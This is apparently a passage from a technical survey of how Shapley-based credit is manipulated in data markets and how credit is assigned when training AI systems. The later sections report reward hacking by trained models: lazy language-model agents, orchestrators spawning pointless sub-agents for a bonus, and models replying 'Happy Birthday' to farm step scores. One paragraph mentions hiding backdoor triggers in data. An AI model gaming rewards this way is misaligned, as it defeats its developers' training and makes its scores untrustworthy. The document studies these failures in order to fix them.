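Manipulation gains nothing under this procedure if it leaves the sets and their representatives unchanged and an owner's combined share of each set does not depend on how many accounts they use. Simply dividing credit equally between accounts violates the second condition. If two independent sellers supply the same item, either can raise their share from 1/2 to 2/3 by submitting it from a second account. Dividing by the number of distinct items works better, but only if the payer can reliably decide who owns an item that several accounts submitted.

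Burnat and Davidson tested the method on an artificial classification task with eight sellers, each selling 60 examples. The table gives the manipulator's total pay as a multiple of what they would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs.

| Manipulation | Equal pay per example | Shapley, by account | Banzhaf, by account | Shapley, grouped by similarity | Shapley, grouped by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
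| Clean split into three accounts | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies under extra names | 1.77 | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near copies under extra names | 1.77 | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Grouping by similarity turned a 74 per cent gain from copying into a 4 per cent loss, as good a result as when the payer knew who owned each account. It had no effect on clean splits, in which a seller divides a dataset among accounts without repeating any example. Similarity checks detect items that resemble each other, but two halves of an ordinary dataset share no items and may be no more alike than two datasets from unrelated sellers.

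Lowering the similarity threshold makes this worse. At the loosest setting tested, the gain from a clean split rose to 1.84 because the check grouped unrelated sellers together. A manipulator with several accounts in such a group can take a larger share of the group's credit. The gain reached 2.46 in another test, where the payer wrongly linked items 40 per cent of the time and divided credit equally between accounts. To catch clean splits, a payer needs evidence about the accounts, such as identity checks or licence records, and sellers lose some privacy.

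The right threshold also varies with the kind of data. Thresholds from 0.90 upwards caught near copies of photographs. For news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 worked but those from 0.95 failed, because the same small alteration changed the measured similarity of a text far more than that of a photograph. Near copies also raised a seller's Shapley pay by only 7 per cent for photographs, compared with 72 per cent for news articles.

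These results cover only attacks that Burnat and Davidson designed in advance. They did not work out what a seller who knew the threshold would do, which would presumably be to alter each copy just enough to escape it. They also measured only payments. If the buyer trains the final model on everything submitted, the copies still distort the model, even though nobody is paid for them.

### Crediting the items instead of the accounts

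Splitting can raise a contributor's total credit even when no piece depends on another. Suppose a model's performance is the square root of the number of training examples, and two sellers have two examples each. Performance is then 2, and each seller gets a credit of 1. If one seller opens a separate account for each example, each account has a Shapley value of about 0.545, which gives that seller 1.09 in total. The other seller's credit falls to 0.91, although nobody has added, removed or copied any examples.

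Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a *shell company attack*. They prove that it pays on average, for data drawn at random from one source, if the expected gain in performance $d(s)$ from adding one more example to a dataset of $s$ examples satisfies

$$d(s) - d(s+1) > d(s+1) - d(s+2)$$

For a model with diminishing returns, this means that each further example adds less than the last, but the decline slows as the dataset grows. They note that machine learning systems often behave this way.

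Lee and colleagues propose calculating a Shapley value for every example and paying each seller the total for the examples they own. In the square-root case, every example gets 0.5, so a seller with two examples gets 1 however many names they use. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that satisfies group versions of the four Shapley axioms and makes a group's credit independent of how everyone else's data are grouped.

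They tested it on an image generator, Stable Diffusion, which they trained further on 30 logos from each of four brands. They then split Google's logos between two accounts, and did the same with Sprite's. When they calculated Shapley values by account, both brands' total royalties rose substantially. Each even earned more than Vodafone on images the model generated when asked for a Vodafone logo. When they calculated Shapley values by image, splitting the logos hardly changed the royalties.

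The rule takes the list of examples as given, so a seller can still add copies to it. Lee and colleagues regard defending against both copying and shell companies for all value functions as an open problem. Burnat and Davidson suggest grouping copies first, then adding up the Shapley values of the resulting sets. This should work if the grouping is reliable and each set has a clear owner. What counts as one example also matters, because a seller who can submit a document page by page may be able to split at that level instead.

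Adding up item values can also reward people for withholding data. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) gives an example with three items, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which are together worth 1 if $a$ is present with at least one of the others. Somebody who owns both $b$ and $c$ gets 1/6 for each, or 1/3 in total. If they withhold $c$, they get 1/2, because $c$ can no longer substitute for $b$ and $b$ becomes necessary. The paper recommends an adjusted rule, the anonymity-proof Shapley value, under which withholding an item in this way no longer increases a person's credit.

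### When Shapley shares resist false names

In some settings, dividing rewards by Shapley value discourages people from using several names. *Proof-of-stake* blockchains reward people who commit coins (their stake) to help maintain a shared ledger. On Ethereum, taking part directly requires 32 ether, so people with less ether form pools. *Pool Formation in Oceanic Games* (Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues, 2025) compares dividing a pool's reward by Shapley value with dividing it in proportion to stake.

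In their model, a pool earns 1 if its stake reaches a threshold $h$ and nothing otherwise. There are a few large holders and an "ocean" of holders who are each too small to affect the outcome. A large holder's Shapley value is the probability that their arrival brings the pool's stake up to the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is $h = 3$, and a holder with 2 units shares a pool with small holders who have another 2. The large holder takes the pool past the threshold if at least 1 unit of small stake arrives before it, which has probability 1/2. Each of the other pools consists of 4 units of small stake. If the large holder moves some stake to one of these under another name, it loses 1/2 in the original pool for each unit moved and earns only 1/4 in the new one. Kiayias and colleagues prove that a large holder never gains by spreading stake over several pools at equilibria of this kind,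 where each large holder shares a pool only with small ones.

Proportional sharing doesn't have this protection. Suppose that $h = 6$. Two holders with 4 units each share one pool, and a third holder with 4 units shares another with two small holders who have 1 unit each. This is an equilibrium if everyone has to keep their stake in one place, and each holder in the first pool gets 1/2. But if one of the first pool's holders moves 1 unit to the second pool under another name, they get 3/7 from the first pool and 1/7 from the second, or 4/7 in total.

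However, Shapley sharing can lead to fewer pools, and the designers of a blockchain usually want many independent ones. Proportional sharing always has an equilibrium with as many pools as possible, while even the best equilibrium under Shapley sharing can have only about three quarters as many. Shapley sharing's protection against splitting also depends on which equilibrium the holders start from. For example, if a pool includes two holders who each have more than half the threshold, either can gain by moving part of their stake to a pool of small holders.

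The proof also assumes that nobody uses two names in the same pool. In the example with a threshold of 3, the large holder could stay in the original pool but split the 2 units equally between two accounts. Kiayias and colleagues' formula would then give each account 3/8, raising the holder's total from 1/2 to 3/4. Proportional sharing doesn't reward this, because two accounts with 1 unit each together get as much as one account with 2.

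## Manipulating the value from which credit is computed

A contributor who uses only one name can still raise their credit by changing the value function, the table of what each group would achieve. They can inflate the values of groups that include them or weaken the groups that don't. If the payer fills in the table by experiment, the contributor may also be able to interfere with the experiments.

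### Dividing an inflated total

Suppose the tutors in the school district get hold of the test questions and drill six children who can't read until they pass. Every line of the foundation's table that includes tutoring is now 6 too high. The table equals the true one plus a table of errors, with 6 for each group that includes the tutors and 0 for every other group. The Shapley value is linear, so the credits add up in the same way:

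$$\phi_i(M) = \phi_i(G) + \phi_i(M - G)$$

Here $M$ is the value function that counts test passes, and $G$ the one that counts children who have learned to read.

In the table of errors, teacher training and books add nothing to any group, so the tutors get credit for all 6 worthless passes. Their credit and their counterfactual impact both rise from 40 to 46. Any other semivalue would also rise by 6, because it averages the tutors' marginal contributions, each of which is 6 too high. The credit computed from the inflated table still satisfies all four Shapley axioms.

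The foundation bears the cost of the error if it pays a fixed price per pass. If it instead divides a fixed sum of 100,000 in proportion to credit, the other two organisations bear the cost. The tutors' payment rises from 40,000 to about 43,400, while the teacher trainers' falls to 37,700 and the book supplier's to 18,900.

The credit for an error doesn't always go to whoever caused it. That depends on which lines of the table contain the error:

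| Where the 6 false passes appear | Training | Books | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group with tutors | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Every group with tutors and books | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the group of all three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The second case could arise if the tutors can drill the children only with the supplier's workbooks. The third could arise if the foundation counts passes in the current year but estimates the other lines from older, honest results. The tutors then have less to gain from cheating, but their partners have less reason to report it. Under counterfactual impact, each of the three would get credit for all 6.

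Burnat and Davidson use a simple bound on such errors to assess their method of grouping related data. If two value functions differ by at most $\Delta$ for every group, no contributor's semivalue differs by more than $2\Delta$, because a marginal contribution is the difference between two values, each of which can be off by $\Delta$. The bound is less reassuring for small contributors. If 100 contributors each deserve 1 unit out of a total of 100, errors of 1 unit per group could nearly triple one contributor's credit or push it below zero. An increase close to the limit requires positive errors for groups that include the contributor and negative errors for the rest.

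### Weakening the alternatives

With two contributors, the first one's Shapley value is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) + v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

The last term is what the second contributor could achieve alone, and it reduces the first contributor's credit. Suppose charity A can produce 10 alone, charity B can produce 8 alone, and together they produce 20. A then persuades B to keep its records in software that only A knows how to run. They still produce 20 together, but B could now produce only 4 alone.

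| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | 20 | 20 |
| A's Shapley value | 11 | 13 |
| B's Shapley value | 9 | 7 |
| A's counterfactual impact | 12 | 16 |
| B's counterfactual impact | 10 | 10 |

Lowering B's fallback by 4 raises A's Shapley value by 2 and A's counterfactual impact by 4. The gain in A's Shapley value comes out of B's credit, but B's counterfactual impact doesn't change. A payer who rewards counterfactual impact would therefore pay for A's gain, and B would have less reason to object to the software.

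A can gain even if the software damages the joint project. If the software also lowers the joint total from 20 to 17, A's Shapley value still rises from 11 to 11.5, and its counterfactual impact rises from 12 to 13. Under both rules, A gains whenever the software reduces B's fallback by more than it reduces the joint total.

As shown earlier, the best outcome is always an equilibrium under counterfactual credit as long as contributors can't change what the others would achieve without them.

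With more contributors, the gain depends on how much weight the credit rule gives to the weakened group. Suppose the tutors persuade the teacher trainers to build their course around the tutors' reading assessments. Without the tutors, training and books would then produce only 48 extra passes instead of 60. The tutors' counterfactual impact rises by the full 12. Their Shapley value rises by a third of that, 4, and the other two contributors lose 2 each.

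Counterfactual impact gives all its weight to the group of all the other contributors, so a contributor knows exactly which group to weaken. The Shapley value gives that group a weight of only $1/n$ when there are $n$ contributors, but this is little protection against somebody who can weaken every group at once, perhaps by withdrawing a tool that all the others use. If each non-empty group without that contributor loses 4 units, the contributor's Shapley value rises by $4(1 - 1/n)$, which is 3.6 with ten contributors.

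A payer could estimate each partner's fallback before the collaboration begins and refuse to revise the estimates later. This removes the reward for weakening a partner afterwards. But the estimates will become less accurate as the partners learn from each other, and A may exaggerate B's weakness when the payer first asks.

### Sabotaging the training runs

In machine learning, a payer can often measure the value of a hypothetical group of contributors by experiment, but may need the contributors' help. For instance, hospitals that can't share patient records can train a model together through *federated learning*. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. To calculate the value of the data, the server has the hospitals repeat the training with some of the data left out, and scores each resulting model. The server never sees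 the records, so it can't easily check that a hospital used the ones it was supposed to.

In the *data overvaluation attack*, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, a contributor keeps a single identity and exaggerates the value of its data. Burnat and Davidson distinguish this attack from the use of extra identities, which they study.

If the server values all of a hospital's data together, the hospital has no reason to sabotage a run, because it takes part only in runs whose scores count in its favour. But if the server values blocks of data separately, such as the records from each year, a run that leaves out one of the hospital's blocks may still use its others. The hospital then has a reason to sabotage that run, because a poor score makes the missing block look more valuable.

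Suppose hospital A has two blocks of data and hospital B has one. A model trained on any single block scores 30, on any two 50, and on all three 60. A uses false labels in the two runs that combine one of its blocks with B's, so each of those runs scores 20 instead of 50. A trains honestly in every other run, including the one with all three blocks, so the final model still scores 60.

| Rule | A, honest | A, after sabotage | B, honest | B, after sabotage |
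|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each block | 40 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out value of each block | 20 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Truth-Shapley | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

According to Burnat and Davidson, Zheng and colleagues showed that contributors can manipulate Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values by exaggerating in this way. Leave-one-out values are probably the most vulnerable, because when a model has plenty of data, removing any one block hardly affects its performance. The block's honest value is therefore close to zero, and a bad score in a single run can multiply it many times.

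Truth-Shapley, their remedy, works in two steps. It first calculates a Shapley value for each hospital as a whole, using only runs in which every participating hospital trains on all its data. In the example, A gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(50 + 60 - 30) = 40$$

Neither of the sabotaged runs appears in this sum. The second step divides A's 40 units between its blocks, again by Shapley value, according to what A would have earned with only some of them. The runs with one of A's blocks affect only this split. If A sabotages only the run that combines its second block with B's, it moves 7.5 units of credit from its second block to its first and gains nothing overall.

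Truth-Shapley keeps budget balance, linearity and the null player requirement. It weakens symmetry, which applies between whole hospitals and between the blocks of one hospital, but not between blocks with different owners. If the model is worthless unless it has all three blocks, the ordinary Shapley value gives each block 20 of the 60 units, while Truth-Shapley gives B's block 30 and each of A's blocks 15.

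The method also assumes that the server has a correct record of who owns each block. If A registered its blocks under two names, the server would treat them as separate hospitals, and A could profit from sabotage again. Submitting its real data is A's best strategy only if A expects that data to produce the highest score in the runs that still count. If A could raise those scores by altering its data to suit the test, Truth-Shapley would reward it for doing so.

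### Data chosen to suit the test

A buyer of training data usually measures its value by how well a model trained on it does on a test set. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (2020) warns that if the test set is biased, sellers may bias their data towards it, which makes the data less valuable for other purposes. Any resulting rise in the score enters the value function, as the six false passes did, and the Shapley value credits it to the sellers.

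Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, tested this on small sets of images. In one test, a model had to tell cats from dogs in pictures drawn in various artistic styles. Style was unrelated to the animal, but the training pictures had a different mix of styles from the test pictures. Chen and colleagues discarded training pictures until the two mixes matched. For comparison, they made a real improvement to the training set by discarding the same number of pictures with wrong labels. They ran similar tests on coloured digits with irrelevant background colours and on photographs of vehicles with altered brightness or contrast.

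They measured the changes in accuracy and in *pointwise mutual information*, the logarithm of how many times more probable the test data become once a model has learned from the training data.

| Images | Accuracy, wrong labels removed | Accuracy, mix matched to test | Information, wrong labels removed | Information, mix matched to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | +0.31 points | +0.54 points | +13.59 | −13.96 |
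| Altered photographs | +7.29 points | +0.82 points | +1.53 | −4.68 |
| Stylised cats and dogs | +2.74 points | +1.00 points | +20.95 | −2.75 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases. A buyer who paid by accuracy would have rewarded a seller for throwing away good pictures. For the digits, the buyer would have paid more for this than for removing wrong labels.

The gains from matching the mix were at most one percentage point, in datasets of 80 to 480 images. They may have been real gains for buyers whose users will see the same mix of styles as the test contains, since those buyers want a model that is more accurate on that mix. Chen and colleagues regard the removal as harmful because a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell implies that discarding data without adding new information can't help a learner that makes the best possible use of its data. Their simple models evidently didn't make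 the best possible use of the data, since they improved when some of it was removed. Losing the data matters most to a buyer who wants to use it for other purposes or with better learning methods.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 comparisons between chatbot answers, chosen in different ways from a pool of about 50,000. Choosing very similar comparisons gave the best accuracy on a test from the same source, 92.61 per cent, and the worst on judgements by Reddit users, 57.12 per cent. Choosing comparisons spread evenly over the pool gave the worst accuracy on the same-source test, 92.16 per cent, and the best on the Reddit judgements, 57.60 per cent. The varied data also had the higher mutual information score, 41 against 26. The two accuracies on each test differ by less than half a point, so this is weak evidence that tailoring training data to one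 test makes a model worse on others. Chen and colleagues also cite Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), who chose training data to match certain benchmarks and found that scores on those benchmarks rose while performance on other tasks fell significantly.

### Hiding the test

If sellers don't know what is in the test set, they can't choose their data to fit it. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* that some secret of this kind is necessary. A seller who knows everything about how the buyer values data can always look for data that exploit the method. For example, if the value depends only on the amount of data, the seller can send each record three times.

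But a hidden test isn't enough if the score is poor. Suppose a seller's records imply that a certain kind of patient has an 80 per cent chance of heart disease. If the seller includes each record three times, the copies count as new evidence, and the model's estimate might rise to 95 per cent. Its accuracy stays the same, because it still predicts disease for all these patients and is still right about 80 per cent of them. Sim and colleagues also point out that a seller could hide a trigger for later misuse in the data without changing the model's most likely answers, so accuracy wouldn't reveal it.

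They therefore use the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden answers:

$$v(D) = \log p(T \mid D) - \log p(T)$$

Here $T$ is the test set and $D$ is the submitted data. This is the same pointwise mutual information that Chen and colleagues use. If the model gave each patient a 50 per cent chance of disease before seeing any data, the honest records are worth 0.19 per patient on average, and the tripled records only 0.05. The tripled records do slightly better on the 80 per cent of patients who have the disease but much worse on the others.

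Sim and colleagues prove that if honest data give every group that includes a seller the highest expected value, honesty also maximises the seller's expected semivalue, such as the Shapley value. The seller's data affect only those groups, so honest data also give the highest average across them. This removes the incentive to spoil a model to hurt a rival's ranking, because the seller would expect dishonest data to reduce their own credit at least as much as anyone else's.

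The proof requires everyone to agree on a Bayesian model, which starts from stated prior beliefs and updates them by the rules of probability. They must also agree on how the model's parameters relate to each seller's data and to the test, and the test data must come from the assumed source. The proof also assumes that each seller expects the others to be honest, so it shows that honesty is an equilibrium, though perhaps not the only one. Sim and colleagues argue that sellers paid by Shapley value would all prefer the honest equilibrium because it has the highest expected total. But a seller might receive more in another equilibrium by getting a larger share of a smaller total.

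Sim and colleagues also tested the rule on four tasks, including predicting heart disease and a power plant's output. In each, three sellers supplied data and one of them tried five manipulations, such as withholding half its data, mislabelling some of it and submitting three copies. That seller's average Shapley value was highest when it was honest in all four tasks. The researchers chose the five manipulations in advance, so the result doesn't show what a seller would find by searching for the most profitable one.

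Adding enough noise to the answers in the test set made some manipulations profitable. Sellers who withheld data or added noise to it made the model less confident, and less confident predictions incurred a smaller loss when the test answers were often wrong. A buyer with a carelessly made test can therefore pay more for worse data, even if the sellers never see the test.

The way a buyer turns credit into money can also undo the guarantee. If the buyer caps payments, honest data and tripled data may both reach the cap and earn the same. If the buyer scales all credits to fit a budget, the scale has to be fixed beforehand. The proof doesn't cover dividing a fixed sum in proportion to the results, as the foundation might, because each seller's data then affect the scale as well as the seller's credit.

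Some buyers have no test set of their own and must use the sellers' data instead. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* proposes paying each seller by the mutual information between their data and everyone else's. If the others are honest, a seller who manipulates their data can only reduce their own payment. But mutual information is symmetric. Sim and colleagues point out that when there are only two sellers, the one with a small, uninformative dataset can therefore earn as much as the one with a much better dataset.

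Sim and colleagues instead set aside part of each seller's data as a test and calculate semivalues on each test. A seller scored on their own test can cheat by making the rest of their data predict it well, so each seller's pay must exclude their own test. Two sellers who contribute equally may then earn different amounts, because they face different tests. In the experiments, a seller who mixed in mislabelled data reduced their own pay and that of the other two sellers, because their honest data was now tested against false answers.

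Hiding a test doesn't show whether it measures what the buyer wants. A seller can match the mix of styles in the test pictures by knowing only the mix, and might guess it from the buyer's description of the product or learn it from earlier payments. The proof doesn't cover a seller with such inside knowledge of the test. Mutual information is also hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues found that their score could fail when the datasets were too small to train a useful model, or so large that the samples being compared overlapped. Burnat and Davidson leave the truthfulness of the data itself to audits, purchasing rules and the law.

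## Credit assignment in the training of AI systems

Charities and data sellers respond to credit because they want money. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm makes an AI system's actions more probable if a high reward follows them and less probable if a low one does. But the reward often arrives only for a whole team's work or for a whole answer. Working out which agent or which step earned it is called the *credit assignment problem*. (An agent here is any program that chooses actions.)

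Suppose two robots deliver parcels in a warehouse, and the reward is the total number delivered each day. Robot A delivers 5 parcels on one route and 3 on another. Robot B is still experimenting and delivers anything from 0 to 10. The reward is 5 if A takes its better route on B's worst day, but 13 if A takes its worse route on B's best day. An algorithm that learned from these two days would steer A towards the worse route. B's results average out over many days, but with dozens of robots this takes a very long time.

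The difficulty in assigning credit during training is noise. Reward isn't scarce, because it is a number and the designer can give every agent the full team reward instead of dividing it. The agents also usually gain nothing by making less effort, so Holmström's theorem about teams that share their output doesn't apply.

### Difference rewards and COMA

One way to reduce the noise is to reward each agent for the difference its action made. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write this *difference reward* as

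$$D^a = r(s, \mathbf{u}) - r(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, c^a))$$

Here $r$ is the team's reward, $s$ the current state and $\mathbf{u}$ the actions of all the agents. In the second term, the others act as before but agent $a$ takes a default action $c^a$. If the default is to stand idle, robot A's difference reward is 5 on the better route and 3 on the worse one, whatever B does. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a similar measure "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, because it compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never existed.

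The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's current action, so any change in that action that raises $D^a$ raises the team's reward by the same amount. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that this holds for any default. But somebody has to choose the default, and each agent needs its own simulation of what would have happened under that default.

The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. Suppose A can spend the morning delivering 1 parcel or parked across the aisle that leads to B's shelves. In the afternoon A has nothing to deliver, and B delivers 10 parcels if the aisle is clear. If A makes its delivery, its difference reward is 1 for the morning and 0 for the afternoon. If it blocks the aisle and moves away at noon, its reward is 0 for the morning and 10 for the afternoon, because B would have delivered nothing if A had stayed put. The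 team's total falls from 11 parcels to 10, but A's total reward rises from 1 to 10. A gains by making B dependent on it, as the charity did when it made its partner dependent on its software.

Foerster and colleagues' own method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), avoids this problem and needs no default action. It trains a *critic*, a network that predicts $Q(s, \mathbf{u})$, the team's total future reward if the agents take the actions $\mathbf{u}$ in state $s$. It then compares the action an agent took with the average of the actions it might have taken:

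$$A^a(s, \mathbf{u}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u')\, Q(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u'))$$

Here $\pi^a(u')$ is the probability that agent $a$ takes action $u'$, given what it has observed. If robot A takes each route half the time, the average is 4 plus B's deliveries, so the better route scores +1 and the worse one −1. In the blocked-aisle example, an accurate critic predicts a total of 11 if A delivers in the morning and 10 if it parks, so parking scores lower.

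The critic uses information about the whole team, but only during training. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. The critic holds the other agents' actions fixed and estimates the value of one agent's possible actions at a time. With five agents and ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs instead of one for each of the 100,000 combinations of actions.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that subtracting something that doesn't depend on an agent's own action doesn't bias the agent's training. If the critic is accurate, COMA therefore moves the agents in the same average direction as the shared reward would, with less noise. Because it leaves the objective unchanged, it can't correct a flawed one. Foerster and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that COMA reaches a locally optimal policy, but agents can still get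 stuck where only a joint change would help, like the charities on their poor joint project.

COMA was tested on battles in the video game StarCraft, where a separate agent with a narrow field of view controlled each unit. It did significantly better on average than similar methods, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that had full information.

### The Shapley Q-value

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Q-value*, divide the predicted future reward among the agents. For each group $C$ of teammates, they define what agent $i$ adds as

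$$\Phi_i(C) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}_{C \cup \{i\}}) - Q(s, \mathbf{a}_C)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_C$ stands for the actions of the agents in $C$. Agent $i$'s *Shapley Q-value* is the average of these amounts, with the usual Shapley weights. The method draws groups at random, and a network estimates what the agent adds to each.

Wang and colleagues argue that the team's total is highest when each agent maximises its own Shapley Q-value. They assume that the value function is *convex*, meaning that an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one, and concede that nobody can guarantee this in applications. But the conclusion can fail even with a convex value function, as it does for the charity that could produce 10 alone or 16 with an idle partner. The Shapley Q-value depends only on the actions taken, so an agent in the charity's position would get 10 for working alone and 8 for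 joining, and would learn to work alone. Under the full team reward or COMA, it would learn to join a partner that was ready to work.

The estimates also have a weakness, because the data don't directly show how to split the team's reward among the agents. The training formula requires the agents' credits to add up to that reward, but training never runs the team with some agents left out.

The method learned faster than its rivals when three agents had to spread out over three targets. On the hardest of three traffic tasks, cars avoided collisions in 87.0 per cent of runs, compared with 85.3 per cent for COMA. On the easiest, it did slightly worse than the best rival. In a task where three predators chased a prey, an agent's credit correlated with its closeness to the prey (measured as one over the distance) at 0.32, compared with 0.13 for COMA. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence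 of fair credit, but the correlation is modest, and closeness is only a rough guide to contribution.

### Teams of language models

Some recent systems divide a task among copies of a language model. In one called ReMA, one copy plans and monitors the work while another carries out the steps, and training gives every turn of their conversation the same reward, based on the final answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that after training, the second copy often returned a blank or repeated the plan, leaving the first to solve the problem. They measured a copy's influence by hiding its message from the model and recording how much the probabilities of the next message changed. The second copy's influence fell almost to zero during training.

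With a 7-billion-parameter model, the trained team averaged 52.0 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.1 for a single model trained on its own.

The two agents share the same parameters, and neither saves effort by being lazy. Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness partly to the training formula, which divides the weight of each turn by the number of turns in the conversation. If one conversation reaches the right answer in two turns and another in six, each turn of the shorter one counts three times as much. Conversations with lazy replies tended to be shorter early in training, so the formula reinforced them. Zhang and colleagues claim that the formula also penalises failed conversations less when they are short, but a larger weight should make the penalty larger.

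Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem. The researchers added one reward for steps that influence the next one, averaged over similar steps in other attempts, and another for discarding earlier work when this makes a correct answer more likely. The team's average score rose to 58.4. Without the influence reward, its score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3 to 45.3. The researchers call their influence measure "Shapley-inspired", though it averages over similar steps rather than over groups of contributors. It also doesn't measure usefulness, so a misleading message could score as well as a helpful one.

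*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a planner and several workers to answer questions with the help of tools. It calls its credit Shapley-based, but its formula for workers is leave-one-out. A worker gets 1 if the final answer is right with its contribution and wrong without it. The method averaged 32.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best rival team.

The planner's credit in this system is proportional to the average of its workers' positive credits. Suppose it asks two workers to look up the same fact independently, and both succeed. Neither was necessary, so both get zero credit, and so does the planner. If it instead splits the question so that both workers are needed, each gets a credit of 1 and the planner's credit is as high as possible. The formula therefore favours plans that fail if any one worker fails, although a separate reward for correct answers counteracts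 this.

The agents in these systems have no goals beyond those that training gives them. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) redistributes rewards by Shapley value among language-model agents that each pursue their own reward, to make cooperation worthwhile for them. The paper notes that Shapley values are difficult to measure directly.

If the designer fixes the list of agents, no agent can open a second account under a false name. But an agent can still block its teammates or leave the work to them, and the team's reward can still contain errors. Some systems no longer have a fixed list, because one agent, the orchestrator, can create others. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes orchestrators that created sub-agents with nothing useful to do, because training gave a bonus for working in parallel. One method, Kimi PARL, counters this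 by adding a term to the reward that evidently depends on finished subtasks.

### Step rewards that can be farmed

A model that writes a long answer alone poses a similar problem, since a reward for the whole answer doesn't show which steps were good. A designer can add rewards for individual steps, but the same model receives all of them, so the most important question is whether they change the total reward.

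Suppose a robot gets a reward of 100 for reaching its charging dock, and the designer adds 1 for every metre it moves closer. The robot can then move back a metre and forward again repeatedly, gaining 1 each time. Given enough time, this yields more reward than docking.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding step rewards doesn't change which policies are best if the rewards have the form

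$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is called *potential-based shaping*. $\Phi$ gives each state a number, its potential. The robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Let $\gamma = 1$, and let the potential be minus the distance to the dock in metres. Moving a metre closer still earns 1, but moving back now costs 1, so going back and forth earns nothing. Along any route, all the potentials cancel except the first and last, and the robot's total bonus is its initial distance from the dock. Every route from the same starting point to the dock gets the same bonus, so the ranking of routes doesn't change. (If the robot can finish in several places, they all need the same potential.)

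### Summed and minimum step rewards

Developers often use a *process reward model* to score each step of an answer for correctness. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. An answer with more high-scoring steps can then receive more credit, even if it never solves the problem.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tried the lowest step score instead. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. In practice, they used a weighted sum that puts most of the weight on the lowest scores. They trained a process reward model on solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, then used it to train three language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the results for one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

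| Reward used in training | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5 |
| Sum of step scores | about 30, after 80 training steps |
| Lowest step score | 48.3 |
| Correct final answers | 48.3 |
| Lowest step score, plus correct final answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

When the process reward model's scores for each reasoning step were summed, training collapsed after only 25 training steps. The reward model gave high scores to reasoning steps that discussed the problem and low scores to faulty attempts at solving it, so the language model learned to discuss problems without solving them.

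Training on the lowest step score worked as well as training on correct answers. On one benchmark, the methods that used step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30 per cent as many training steps. *Stop Summation* gives the average for training on the lowest step score as 49.3, but the five scores it lists average 48.3. For one of the three models, about nine tenths of the gain from adding correct answers came from a single benchmark, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. For the other two models, adding correct answers raised the average by 2 and 3 points.

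When a model's reward depends on its lowest step score, padding an answer with extra steps can't raise the reward, but leaving out a difficult step can. After 270 training steps, the model trained only on step scores began to game them. In failures of this kind, models replied with phrases such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it evaluated each step without information about whether a solution would follow.

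A model can also game the reward by using fewer steps. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average reward per step of other answers to the same problem. This penalised answers with many steps, so the model learned to write each answer as a single, very long step.

### Dividing one reward among the words

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the reward for a whole answer among the answer's parts by Shapley value. The parts can be tokens (words or pieces of words), phrases or sentences. To value a group of parts, the method blanks out the rest of the answer and has the reward model score what remains. The language model gets each part's Shapley value as a reward when it finishes that part. In one film review, "disturbing to sit through" got negative credit and "moving" got +4.0.

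Treating grammatically related parts as blocks, an approximation known as the Owen value, reduces the number of groups. Even so, 1,000 training steps on a summarisation task took 48 hours on a graphics processor when the parts were tokens and 7 hours when they were phrases.

The table shows the average reward-model score after training, over five runs.

| Task | Whole reward at the end | Reward spread evenly over tokens | SCAR |
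|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

AI judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those from standard training in 61.2 per cent of comparisons, and its responses to instructions in 56.3 per cent. The language models tested were small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters. SCAR also needs a reward model that can score incomplete text, so it cannot use a program that checks only final answers.

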